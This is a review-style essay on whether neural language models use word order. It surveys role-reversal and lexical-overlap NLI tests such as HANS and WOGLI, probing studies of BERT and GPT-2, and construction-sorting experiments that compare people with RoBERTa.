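The shuffling tests started from ordinary sentences, and in most ordinary sentences the words alone suggest the meaning. A reader given "chef", "chopped" and "onion" in any order knows that the chef chopped the onion. Word order is redundant in such sentences, so a model that ignores it can still get the meaning right.

In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) measured how often people can tell which noun does the action without word order or grammatical endings. They took clauses with a subject, a verb and an object from English and Russian text, removed the endings that show grammatical role, and showed people the verb followed by the two nouns in random order. English speakers chose the correct noun 88 to 90 percent of the time in four versions of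 the experiment. Russian speakers did so 86.7 percent of the time, although Russian normally relies on the missing endings.

Clauses in which a person acts on a thing, such as "guys cooked food", were the easiest. People did worst on clauses with a thing as subject and a person as object, as in "shops have owners", and next worst on clauses with two living participants, as in "Petrarch meets Laura". Only 88 of the 1,090 English clauses had two living participants, yet these are the clauses most like "the dog bit the man".

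Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammatical cues are necessary in at most 10 to 15 percent of such clauses. That may be too low, because a person who guesses between two nouns is right half the time. If people knew the answer for a share $k$ of the clauses and guessed on the rest, their accuracy would be $k+(1-k)/2$, and an accuracy of 89 percent gives $k=0.78$. On that assumption, the words alone don't determine the answer in about 22 percent of clauses. Consistent with this, more than nine in ten people chose the right answer for only about 70 percent of the English clauses.

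The experiment excluded clauses with pronouns, which made up about 85 percent of the English clauses in the original sample. Two thirds of these pronouns have a form, such as "I" or "them", that reveals their role. Mahowald and colleagues estimate a higher figure when they include these clauses, with English word order redundant about 95 percent of the time.

They also trained a small neural network on the same task, using fixed word vectors in 30 languages. Its median accuracy was 87 percent, ranging from 65 percent on a Chinese corpus to 99 percent on a Hungarian one. Hungarian marks objects with an ending, and the network's input included these endings. These results concern only who did what to whom. Recovering every relation in a long sentence from its words alone would be harder.

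A model that ignores word order would therefore identify the subject in roughly nine out of ten clauses, and its failures on the rest would be hard to see in its average score. To find out whether a model uses order, researchers need items in which the words alone don't determine the answer.

### Comparisons and reversed roles

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, built such items from comparisons. With the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man", they paired these hypotheses:

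| Entailed hypothesis | Contradictory hypothesis | InferSent's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The woman is more cheerful than the man | The man is more cheerful than the woman | 50.4 |
| The man is less cheerful than the woman | The woman is less cheerful than the man | 50.4 |
| The man is not more cheerful than the woman | The woman is not more cheerful than the man | 45.2 |

The two hypotheses in each row contain the same words, so a bag-of-words model can't score above 50 percent. InferSent, the recurrent network from the shuffling study, did no better, although it scored 84.8 percent on SNLI, the task it was trained on.

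When the premise and hypothesis had the same words, InferSent mostly answered "entailment". Its training data encouraged this, since a third of all SNLI pairs are contradictions but only 8.5 percent of the 1,000 pairs with the highest lexical overlap are. InferSent did respond to order a little. On the pairs with "not", it labelled the contradictory hypotheses as entailments more often than it did the entailed ones, perhaps because it had learned that a changed word order makes entailment less likely.

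Dasgupta and colleagues then trained InferSent from scratch on SNLI plus 40,000 comparison pairs, which made the training set about 7 percent larger. Its accuracy on comparison pairs held out for testing rose from 45 to over 99 percent, and its SNLI score stayed at 85 percent. The test pairs followed the same sentence patterns as the training pairs, so the result shows that the network can learn these patterns from word order, but not whether it learned anything more general.

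Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, reversed the roles in SNLI sentences. They changed the entailed hypothesis "A woman is using a large umbrella" to "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", which contradicts the premise. Three networks trained on normal SNLI got between 1 and 5 percent of the reversals right. After retraining with reversals in the data, a recurrent network and a transformer got 98 and 99 percent. The third network, Decomposable Attention, which matches words between premise and hypothesis without any information about their position, got 50 percent.

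That success is weaker evidence that the models compared roles across the two sentences, because an umbrella using a woman is absurd whatever the premise says. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 96 percent of the reversals right. Kim and colleagues therefore also swapped people's names, as in "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name". Either version of such a sentence is plausible, and the hypothesis-only classifier got only 16 percent right. After retraining, the transformer got 75 percent of these, the recurrent network 62 percent and Decomposable Attention 14 percent. There were only 69 test items, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that learning to compare roles is harder than learning to spot nonsense.

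### HANS and the lexical overlap heuristic

The best-known test of this kind is HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed it to catch three rules of thumb that usually give the right label on MNLI but are not valid:

| Heuristic | What the model assumes | Pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
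| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

These pairs test different abilities. In the lexical overlap pairs, the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise, so the label depends on order. In the subsequence pairs, the hypothesis keeps the premise's word order, and the model has to work out that "near the actor" modifies "the doctor". The constituent pairs depend on the meaning of words such as "if" and "unless", so a low score on them is weak evidence of how a model handles word order.

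Training on MNLI favors the heuristics because they usually give the right label when they apply. Of the 392,702 training pairs, 2,419 have a hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise, and 2,158 of those are labeled "entailment". In 133 of the remaining 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model can label them correctly by detecting the negation.

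McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 templates, ten for each heuristic, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. The correct label is entailment for half of the templates. Almost any noun in the vocabulary can plausibly be the subject or object of any verb, so a model can't use plausibility to tell whether the judge called the lawyer or the lawyer called the judge.

They trained four networks on MNLI: Decomposable Attention, the recurrent network ESIM, SPINN (which combines words along a grammatical tree) and BERT-base. All four were right on at least 93 percent of the pairs labelled entailment. The table shows their accuracy on the other half, in percent, first after training on MNLI alone and then after training with 30,000 added pairs built like those in HANS. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

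| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Lexical overlap, extra training | Subsequence, extra training | Constituent, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 1 | 2 | 3 | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| ESIM | 1 | 2 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SPINN | 2 | 6 | 11 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| BERT-base | 16 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

BERT got 16 percent of the lexical overlap pairs right, but its accuracy varied widely by sentence type. It scored 39 percent on pairs with "and", such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" paired with "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0 percent on plain role reversals, such as "The judge called the lawyer" paired with "The lawyer called the judge". The same model scored 84 percent on MNLI.

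The items are not unreasonably hard. Three linguists who did not know the dataset got 97 percent right, and crowdworkers got 76 percent. The crowdworkers made about as many mistakes on entailed pairs as on non-entailed pairs, so word overlap probably did not mislead them.

The extra pairs added about 8 percent to the original training data, and BERT's score on MNLI hardly changed (84.1 to 84.4 percent). Since the extra pairs came from the same templates as the test, BERT could have memorised the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing on those.

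BERT got 100 percent of the role reversals right without having seen any in training. It also correctly rejected 93 percent of pairs like "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" and "The senator saw the actor", where the first sentence does not entail the second. But it did badly on passives, rejecting every pair, including the valid ones, when the only passives in its training data were invalid pairs, and accepting invalid pairs when it had seen only valid ones.

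They also tested BERT on comparison pairs from Dasgupta and colleagues, which differ from HANS in both vocabulary and grammatical structure. On pairs that are not entailed, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28 to 73 percent for short pairs, but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones. BERT had learned to rely less on word overlap as a sign of entailment, and this partly carried over to new sentences.

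### Not using word order and not being able to

BERT answered "entailment" to nearly every HANS item, whereas a confused model would have made mistakes on both labels. This pattern shows that the classifier relied on word overlap. It doesn't show whether the pretrained model could have used word order, because ignoring word order leads to the wrong answer on very few MNLI examples.

With extra training pairs, BERT reached 100 percent on the lexical overlap items, so it was able to use word order. Adding the same pairs did not help Decomposable Attention, because that network has no access to order. BERT's result shows more than the entropy training and Forced Invalidation experiments, because the lexical overlap items test who did what, while the models in those experiments learned to spot scrambled sentences.

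BERT's success alone does not show that the ability came from pretraining. ESIM, which was not pretrained as a language model, also reached 100 percent, so thirty thousand training pairs were evidently enough to teach a network these patterns almost from scratch.

Adding fewer training examples gives a better test of why BERT fails. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) compares two explanations. Under the Missed Connection Hypothesis, BERT learns the relevant syntax in pretraining, but MNLI does not teach it to apply that knowledge to inference. Under the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, BERT lacks the knowledge. Adding a small number of sentence pairs with a single construction made BERT more sensitive to syntax in general, which supports the first explanation. BERT did not improve on some other constructions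 with so few added pairs, and the second explanation may be right for those.

Both hypotheses can therefore be true of the same model. BERT may have learned that the noun before an active verb is usually the one that acts, and still be poor at identifying which clause a noun belongs to when several clauses are stacked.

### German, where the object can come first

In English, swapping the nouns changes who does what to whom, so a model could do well on role reversals by treating any change of order as a sign of non-entailment. That shortcut fails in German, where articles can show which noun is the object. "Der Arzt warnt den Anwalt" means "the doctor warns the lawyer". "Den Anwalt warnt der Arzt" reverses the nouns but means the same thing, while "Der Anwalt warnt den Arzt" means "the lawyer warns the doctor". All three sentences use the same five words, so the correct answer depends on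 which article comes before which noun.

Reinig and Markert (2023), in *Can current NLI systems handle German word order?*, built a dataset called WOGLI on this principle. Each of its 16,971 premises has one hypothesis that puts the object first but keeps the meaning, and another that swaps who acts and who is acted on. All the nouns refer to people, so both versions are plausible. In some sentences the noun endings or the verb form also change, which gives the model another clue.

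They fine-tuned three encoders on a German machine translation of MNLI. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Model | German NLI test | Same meaning, object first | Roles reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German BERT-base | 76.7 | 100 | 0.3 |
| GBERT-large | 84.7 | 87.9 | 27.4 |
| Multilingual BERT-base | 75.2 | 100 | 0.02 |

The base models labelled almost everything as entailment, just as BERT did on HANS. GBERT-large did somewhat better, though its score on reversed roles varied a lot between runs. The translated training data gave the models few examples of object-first sentences. In ordinary German, about 14 percent of main clauses with a direct object put the object first, but only 1.8 percent of comparable hypotheses in the translated data do.

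When Reinig and Markert added 1,037 premises, each with two hypotheses, to the training data, making up about half a percent of it, GBERT-large scored 99.98 percent on the rest of WOGLI. With only 102 premises, it scored 88 percent on the reversed roles and 85 percent on the object-first sentences. So few examples could hardly have taught the model German grammar, which suggests that it had learned most of what it needed in pretraining.

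But a model could also have solved WOGLI without comparing roles. Every premise puts the subject first, every entailed hypothesis puts the object first, and every non-entailed one puts the subject first, so the model could learn that a hypothesis beginning with its object is entailed. Reinig and Markert tested this with hypotheses that put the object first and also reverse the roles, such as "Den Arzt warnt der Anwalt". GBERT-large got 23 percent of these right after the larger addition, with scores again varying widely between runs, and less than 1 percent after the smaller one.

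The model did better on three other new sets, which replaced the subject with a pronoun, used verbs with a different case or added a second object. After the larger addition, it got at least 91 percent of the reversed roles right in each. But object-first order is still linked to entailment in these sets, so the simple rule would work on them too. Even that rule depends on word order, since the model has to see which noun comes first. Still, the near-perfect WOGLI score overstates how well the model understood who warned whom.

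### Grammatical role inside BERT and GPT-2

Fine-tuning complicates all these results because it can add abilities as well as reveal them. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, avoided this problem by examining vectors from BERT-base and GPT-2 without fine-tuning. For each layer, they trained a probe to tell from a single noun's vector whether the noun was the subject or object of its clause. The training set was 1,728 nouns from normal sentences, half of them subjects.

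A probe can succeed on normal sentences by learning that chefs tend to be subjects and onions objects. So the researchers also trained a probe on the fixed word vectors, before the model adds any context, and used it to sort the test nouns. A noun counted as prototypical if this probe guessed its role correctly, as with "chef" in "the chef chopped the onion", and as non-prototypical if the probe guessed wrong, as with "onion" in "the onion chopped the chef".

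Probe accuracy was high in every layer for prototypical nouns. For non-prototypical nouns, it was poor in the early layers, where the vectors still mostly reflected the word itself, and rose gradually through the first half of the network. By the later layers, the probes could identify a noun's role even when it was unexpected. Averaging over all nouns would hide this improvement, because most nouns are prototypical and the average is high in every layer.

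The vectors of non-prototypical nouns could still reflect which other words are in the sentence rather than their order. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the subject and object of sentences. Both versions contain the same words, so a bag-of-words model could not tell them apart. The researchers compared the probe's answers for the same noun as the object of the original sentence and as the subject of the swapped one. The answers diverged through the layers, and in the higher layers the probes classified both versions accurately.

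The swap was automatic and produced some odd sentences, such as "A hand raises her girl". These suit the test because plausibility doesn't help the model interpret them. GPT-2 gave similar results, even though a decoder computes the vector for a subject before it processes the verb. It must rely on the text before the noun, such as the fact that no verb has appeared yet.

The probes might only detect whether a noun comes early or late in the sentence. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested probes on sentences scrambled so that no word moved more than two places. These probes did no better than chance on non-prototypical nouns, so rough position was not enough. The control is imperfect for short clauses. In "the chef chopped the onion", moving each noun two places can put "onion" before "chef", so the scrambling may remove the information that the control was supposed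 to keep.

These results support the view that pretraining gives BERT the ability it seemed to lack on HANS. They also fit the earlier finding that scrambling affects later layers more than the first. However, the probes do not show that a model uses this information, and BERT usually does not use it after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI.

### Overlap in current models

Encoders fine-tuned on MNLI still fail in the same way. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base with normal training got 9.5 percent of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right, though results varied widely between runs. The paper's method, which identifies shortcuts in the training data and trains the model to rely on them less, raised this to 54 percent, slightly better than guessing, and lowered MNLI accuracy by about one point. The improvement also varied widely between runs.

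*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes fine-tuned classifiers that labelled 94.7 percent of HANS pairs as entailment, although only half of them are. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the input was meant to correct this bias, but the models overcorrected and labelled about 87 percent of the pairs as non-entailment.

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prompted several large models with 3,000 HANS pairs per heuristic, without examples or fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy in percent on entailed and non-entailed pairs.

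| Model | Lexical overlap, entailed | Lexical overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, entailed | Constituent, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 100 | 95.8 | 73.5 | 96.7 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 | 97.7 | 88.6 | 48.6 | 77.9 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.5 | 83.8 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 67.5 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.9 | 40.7 | 61.6 | 53.8 | 77.8 | 34.9 |
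| Mistral 7B | 53.9 | 96.2 | 57.9 | 73.9 | 48.8 | 75.9 |

GPT-4 solved the pairs in which word order decides the answer. Its mistakes were on pairs whose hypothesis keeps the word order of the premise, which require understanding sentence structure or words like "unless". Gemini-Pro made this sort of error in its written reasoning when it concluded from "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" that the professor had recommended them. Mistral's score of 96.2 percent overstates its ability, because it rejected many hypotheses regardless of their content and scored only 53.9 percent on entailed pairs.

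Adding examples to the prompt can lower accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues added three examples from MNLI, Llama 2 70B fell from 40.7 to 3.6 percent on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, while GPT-4 stayed at 99.3 percent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually helped the weaker models. It raised GPT-4's accuracy to 94 percent on the non-entailed constituent pairs but lowered it to 61.3 percent on the non-entailed subsequence pairs.

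Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that examples had the opposite effect. They tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had only been pretrained. The models did poorly on HANS without examples, but a single example improved their results considerably, and the larger Llama models did better than the smaller ones. The two studies used different models, but the source of the examples may matter more. Yuan and colleagues took theirs from MNLI, where overlap is a reliable clue. Madaan and colleagues took theirs from each benchmark's own data, so the HANS examples could show a model that overlap is misleading. If so, a few examples in a prompt help in the same way that extra training pairs helped BERT.

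Memorisation probably does not explain the good scores. Madaan and colleagues trained two models and found almost no HANS items when they searched the training data for matching eight-token strings.

Word choice still influences large models in other ways. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that their inference scores tended to fall as premise and hypothesis shared less wording, though pairs with less shared wording often had longer sentences too. When *Caliper* (2026) removed the familiar nouns from questions about cause and effect, the scores of nine leading models fell by an average of 30 points on one benchmark and 18 on another. Dependence on familiar words is a weakness, but it differs from insensitivity to word order, because a model could track perfectly who did what and still reason badly about unfamiliar things.

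## Sorting sentences by verb or by construction

Role reversals keep the sentence pattern and exchange the people in it. Li and colleagues did the opposite in their first experiment, keeping the verb and changing the pattern. They took the design from a study of people. Bencini and Goldberg (2000), in *The Contribution of Argument Structure Constructions to Sentence Meaning*, gave 17 people sixteen sentences on cards and asked them to make four piles according to overall meaning. The sentences combine four verbs with four constructions:

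| Verb | Resultative | Transitive | Caused motion | Ditransitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| get | Dana got the mattress inflated | Michelle got the book | Laura got the ball into the net | Beth got Liz an invitation |
| slice | Nancy sliced the tire open | Barbara sliced the bread | Meg sliced the ham onto the plate | Jennifer sliced Terry an apple |
| take | Rachel took the wall down | Audrey took the watch | Kim took the rose into the house | Paula took Sue a message |
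| throw | Lyn threw the box apart | Anita threw the hammer | Pat threw the keys onto the roof | Chris threw Linda the pencil |

Sorting by row groups sentences with the same verb, and sorting by column groups sentences with the same construction. In 1970 the psychologists Healy and Miller used a similar task to compare verbs with subjects. People sorted more by verb, and Healy and Miller concluded that the verb is the main determinant of sentence meaning. Bencini and Goldberg wanted to know whether the construction matters too. Their task gives the verb an advantage, because people tend to sort by a single feature and a repeated verb is easy to see on the cards. Even so, seven of the 17 participants sorted entirely by construction, none sorted entirely by verb, and the other ten made mixed piles.

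### Counting the cards that have to move

To score a mixed sort, the researchers count how many cards would have to change piles to turn it into a pure verb sort, and how many to turn it into a pure construction sort. If $n_{k,v}$ is the number of cards with verb $v$ in pile $k$, the deviation from a verb sort is

$$D_{\text{verb}}=16-\max_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{4}n_{k,\pi(k)}$$

Here $\pi$ assigns a different verb to each pile, and the maximum selects the assignment that leaves the most cards in place. The deviation from a construction sort, $D_{\text{con}}$, is defined the same way, with constructions in place of verbs.

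If someone sorts purely by construction, no card has to move, so $D_{\text{con}}=0$. The transitive pile contains one card with each verb (the hammer, the book, the bread and the watch). Whichever verb gets that pile, one card can stay and three must leave. The same is true of the other three piles, so $D_{\text{verb}}=4\times3=12$. A pure verb sort gives the reverse, $D_{\text{verb}}=0$ and $D_{\text{con}}=12$.

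No sort can score more than 12 on either measure, because some assignment always lets at least four cards stay. A card can stay on both measures only if its pile is assigned both its verb and its construction, and each pile has at most one such card. If we count each card once for each measure, at most $16+4=20$ of the 32 can stay, so a sort's two scores must add up to at least 12. A low score on one measure therefore means a high score on the other, but both can be high. If each pile contains four cards with different verbs and different constructions, the sort scores 12 on both measures.

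### How people sorted

Bencini and Goldberg ran the task twice, and later researchers gave nearly the same English sentences to learners. The table shows the average number of cards that would have to move. The figures for the English speakers and for Liang's 2002 study of Chinese learners come from Valenzuela Manzanares and Rojo López's *What can language learners tell us about constructions?*

| Group | To reach a verb sort | To reach a construction sort |
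|---|---|---|
| English speakers, first run | 9.8 | 3.2 |
| English speakers, second run | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 46 Chinese beginners | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| 31 Chinese intermediate learners | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| 33 Chinese advanced learners | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| 20 German learners | 8.85 | 3.45 |
| 50 Spanish learners | 8.94 | 3.52 |
| 16 Spanish learners, another university | 6.0 | 6.75 |
| 11 Spanish learners, same university as the 16 | 6.9 | 5.8 |

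In the first run, the instructions included examples of how sentences with similar words can differ in meaning, such as "kick the bucket" and "kick the dog". Bencini and Goldberg suspected that these examples had discouraged people from sorting by verb. When they left the examples out of the second run, the preference for constructions disappeared. They also weakened their claim. Their one-page report (1999) was titled *Constructions as the Main Determinants of Sentence Meaning*, while their 2000 article presents constructions as a strong influence alongside the verb.

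Some of the averages add up to less than 12 (11.2 for the second run, 11.5 for the intermediate learners), which is impossible under the counting rule above. The researchers must have scored some sorts by hand slightly differently, so comparisons with scores computed by a program are approximate.

Gries and Wulff (2005), in *Do foreign language learners also have constructions?*, tested the German learners with the second run's instructions, replacing "slice" with "cut". Their medians are more informative than their averages. Half of the learners were within one card of a pure construction sort, so the average distance of 3.45 cards comes from a minority who sorted quite differently. An average near 6 on both measures could likewise come from people who all mixed the two principles or from two groups who each followed one.

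The Chinese results suggest that learners move from sorting by verb to sorting by construction as their English improves, and a study of Italian learners found the same. The rest of the table fits this pattern less well, because the German learners and the larger Spanish group sorted more by construction than Bencini and Goldberg's English speakers did when given no examples.

People may also sort sentences by how they look rather than what they mean. Martínez Vázquez (2004), in *Learning Argument Structure Generalizations in a Foreign Language*, had the two smaller Spanish groups translate the sentences as well as sort them. One student sorted entirely by verb but translated the four sentences with "got" using three different Spanish verbs, one of them meaning "to inflate", so that student had evidently not grouped the sentences by meaning.

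The same doubt applies to construction sorts. None of the 27 students understood "Lyn threw the box apart" to mean that Lyn broke the box. Most thought she had put it aside. Four of the first 16 still sorted entirely by construction, so they placed this sentence with "Nancy sliced the tire open" without seeing the meaning the two share. They probably noticed that both end in a single word after the object.

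### The same task for language models

Li and colleagues adapted the task in four steps.

1. They generated 1,000 sets of sixteen English sentences. For each set they drew four verbs from a pool of ten that fit all four constructions (cut, hit, get, kick, pull, punch, push, slice, tear and throw), then filled in names, objects and endings at random from options that suited the verb.
2. They ran each sentence through a model and averaged the contextual embeddings of its tokens, which gives one vector per sentence. They used the second-to-last layer because the last one is more specialised for predicting words.
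3. They grouped the sixteen vectors into four clusters with agglomerative clustering. This method starts with every sentence on its own and keeps merging the closest groups, here by Euclidean distance, until four remain. The clusters can differ in size, whereas most of the human studies asked for four piles of four.
4. They computed $D_{\text{verb}}$ and $D_{\text{con}}$, using an algorithm that finds the best assignment of clusters to verbs or constructions.

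Li and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion tokens, and four MiniBERTa models, versions of RoBERTa that other researchers had pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. They used the amount of pretraining text as a stand-in for a learner's proficiency.

Only the model trained on 1 million tokens sorted more by verb than by construction. The model trained on 10 million tokens sorted more by construction, and this preference grew with each larger amount of training text. All the differences were statistically significant. When Li and colleagues plotted one set of sentences in two dimensions, the constructions formed visible clusters in RoBERTa. The clusters were hard to make out in the model trained on 100 million tokens and absent in the smallest model.

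A few dimensions with very large values can dominate the distances between contextual embeddings, so Li and colleagues rescaled every dimension to have the same average and spread. The results hardly changed.

Li and colleagues compare this trend with the one among Chinese learners, and the two are similar. But where the human trend ends depends on which native speakers are used to represent full proficiency. They averaged Bencini and Goldberg's two runs, which by the figures above gives about 7.7 for the verb and 4.5 for the construction. Using the second run alone would have put native speakers close to the beginners.

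For German, Italian and Spanish, they used sentences from the human studies in those languages and tested multilingual BERT alongside a model trained on the one language. All the models preferred constructions, while people's behaviour varied:

| Language | How people sorted | How both models sorted |
|---|---|---|
| German | 40 people, mainly by verb | by construction |
| Italian | 25 learners of Italian, by construction | by construction |
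| Spanish | 16 native speakers, 30 piles by construction, 32 by verb and 2 mixed | by construction |

Li and colleagues warn against reading much into these results. Each language has only one set of sixteen sentences, which is too little data to establish statistical significance. Human sorting is sensitive to small changes, as the two English runs show, and the German participants had just taken part in a different experiment that may have influenced them. They therefore do not attribute the differences between languages to grammar.

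### What else separates the four constructions

The experiment shows that the verb does not dominate the averaged vectors of the larger models, even though it is the one word of substance that deliberately recurs within each set. Li and colleagues go further and conclude that RoBERTa can generalise meaning from abstract constructions without lexical overlap. For the dispute about word order, the difficulty is that the four constructions do not differ only in order. These sentences come from one of their generated sets:

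| Construction | Example | Words | Names | Nouns | "the" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | Harry sliced the bread | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Ditransitive | Henry sliced Eric the box | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Caused motion | Sam sliced the ball onto the bed | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | a preposition |
| Resultative | John sliced the book apart | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | an adjective or adverb |

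Someone who saw only the scrambled words could sort these sentences by construction. The one with two names is ditransitive, the one with two nouns and a preposition is caused motion, and so on. An average of word vectors contains this information if words of the same class have similar vectors. Averaging also limits the verb's influence, since the verb contributes a quarter of the average for a transitive sentence and only a seventh for a caused-motion one.

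A small calculation shows how a model with no access to order could still prefer constructions. Suppose that each word's vector is the sum of a part of length $g$, which it shares with all words of its class, and a part of length 1 that is its own, with all these parts at right angles to one another. "Harry sliced the bread" and "George cut the ball" have the same construction. Their class parts cancel, as does "the", and six words remain, each with weight one quarter. The squared distance between the two averages is

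$$6\times\left(\tfrac14\right)^2=0.375$$

"Harry sliced the bread" and "John sliced the book apart" have the same verb. The words' own parts contribute the first bracket below, and the different mixture of classes contributes the second:

$$\left[\tfrac{2}{16}+\tfrac{3}{25}+2\left(\tfrac14-\tfrac15\right)^2\right]+\left[4\left(\tfrac14-\tfrac15\right)^2+\left(\tfrac15\right)^2\right]g^2=0.25+0.05\,g^2$$

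The sentence about Harry is closer to the sentence with the same verb when $g$ is below about 1.6, and closer to the sentence with the same construction when $g$ is above that. The crossing point differs for other pairs of constructions but is never much above 2.

This could also explain the trend with training data. A model trained on only a million tokens has seen many words just a few times, so it may not yet treat "Harry" and "George" as the same kind of word. With more training data, its representations of words in the same class become more alike, $g$ rises, and the sentences cluster by construction instead of by verb. Real contextual embeddings are much more complicated than this, and the probes of Papadimitriou and colleagues showed that the later layers of BERT encode which noun is the subject. Word order may well contribute to the clusters, but the sorting experiment cannot show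 how much.

Li and colleagues made sure that sentences of the same construction shared no main content words, but the sentences can still share other words. In the sample set, "onto" and "into" each occur twice among the caused-motion sentences, and "apart" occurs twice among the resultatives. Several of the ten verbs are also close in meaning. The sample includes both "cut" and "slice", for example, and a model that groups sentences by the meaning of their verbs will tend to merge the two, which raises its deviation from a verb sort.

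On the other hand, most of the verbs are more specific than "get" and "take", and specific verbs seem to encourage sorting by verb. Gries and Wulff found that people grouped sentences with "cut" together over 40 percent more often than sentences with the other verbs. The nouns don't help identify the constructions either, since "ball" appears once in each of the four.

Spanish has even clearer clues. Every ditransitive sentence in the set contains "le" and "a", as in "Alfonso le rompió las gafas a Pepe" (Alfonso broke Pepe's glasses). The sentences about accidents all contain "se le", and the fourth group, which describes how easily something breaks or bends, has "se" without "le". A model could sort these sentences by construction from the short words alone. Sorting them by verb is harder because the verb's ending changes, as in "rompió", "rompieron" and "rompe".

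### A control for word order

Li and colleagues discuss lexical overlap only for their second experiment, which uses random words and is the main basis for their argument about word order. Their appendix contains plots and lists of sentences but no control for length or word class. Li's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, describes the sorting experiment again without adding such a control. The 2023 review *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* reasons that the models must have recognised a shared pattern, because the sentences had no words in common. This inference overlooks word classes, which sentences can share even when they have no words in common.

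Two simple baselines would help. One repeats the clustering with fixed word vectors, which contain no information about the sentence. The other scrambles the words of each sentence before giving it to the model. If the constructions still formed clusters after scrambling, the preference would not depend on word order. If the clusters disappeared, the cause could be the loss of the pattern, or the model might handle ungrammatical input badly.

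A more decisive control would use constructions that differ only in word order, and it could be built from two of Li and colleagues' sentences. "James kicked the door open" is a resultative, in which the kick opens the door. "James kicked the open door" is a transitive sentence about a door that was already open. "David got the ball stuck" and "David got the stuck ball" differ in the same way. The sentences in each pair have the same words and word classes.

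With eight verbs and both versions of each sentence, the task would be to sort sixteen sentences into two clusters of eight. A bag-of-words model gives both versions the same vector, so they always land in the same cluster, and exactly eight sentences would have to move to sort them all by construction. A model that consistently needed fewer moves would have to be using word order. A result near eight moves would be harder to interpret, because averaging the word vectors can hide order information that the separate vectors contain. Even a perfect sort would not show whether the model had represented the result of the kick or only the position of the adjective, because clustering picks up any regular difference between vectors.

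*Convergent Representations of Linguistic Constructions in Human and Artificial Neural Systems* (2026) compares constructions in the brain with constructions in language models. Brain activity differed between constructions mainly at the end of the sentence, when the whole pattern is known. Classifiers distinguished ditransitives from resultatives most reliably, while other pairs overlapped. The timing and the pattern of similarities resembled those found in recurrent and transformer models, which suggests that constructions are a real regularity for both brains and models. The comparison does not isolate word order, however. A ditransitive typically has two noun phrases after the verb, while a resultative has one noun phrase and an adjective, so any system that registers word classes could tell them apart.

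## Nonsense sentences and the meaning of their pattern

After the nonsense sentence "He daxed her the norp", people recognise "gave" as a real word faster than after a nonsense sentence with a different pattern. Johnson and Goldberg (2013), in *Evidence for automatic accessing of constructional meaning*, concluded that the ditransitive pattern evokes giving even when none of the content words means anything. Li and colleagues modelled their second experiment on this one, and they offer that second experiment as evidence against the claim that language models are insensitive to word order.

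Forty students took part. On each trial they had one second to read a nonsense sentence aloud. Three tenths of a second later a string of letters appeared, and they pressed a key to indicate whether it was a real word. Half of the participants saw "gave" after a ditransitive sentence, and the other half saw it after a sentence like "She vakoed it from her". The priming effect is the difference between the two average reaction times.

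Each construction had three target verbs. One occurs in it often, one less often, and one has a related meaning but almost never occurs in it. The table shows the priming effects in milliseconds. A positive number means people were faster after the matching pattern.

| Construction | Nonsense sentence | Frequent verb | Rarer verb | Related verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditransitive | He daxed her the norp | gave, 137 | handed, 135 | transferred, 106 |
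| Resultative | She jorped it miggy | made, 86 | turned, −35 | transformed, −7 |
| Caused motion | He lorped it on the molp | put, 104 | placed, 82 | decorated, 6 |
| Removal | She vakoed it from her | took, 120 | removed, 128 | ousted, 132 |
| Average | | 111 | 77 | 59 |

The related verbs are the best test of meaning, since people might link "gave" to the pattern only because the two often occur together. In a corpus of 400 million words, Johnson and Goldberg found 2,365 cases of "gave" followed by a pronoun, "the" and a noun, but none with "transferred". The effect for related verbs was significant across participants but not across the four verbs, and all of it came from "transferred" and "ousted". Johnson and Goldberg leave the question of these verbs open. They acknowledge that priming may not prove that a construction "has" meaning, but argue that a pattern that brings "give" to mind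 already helps a listener interpret the sentence.

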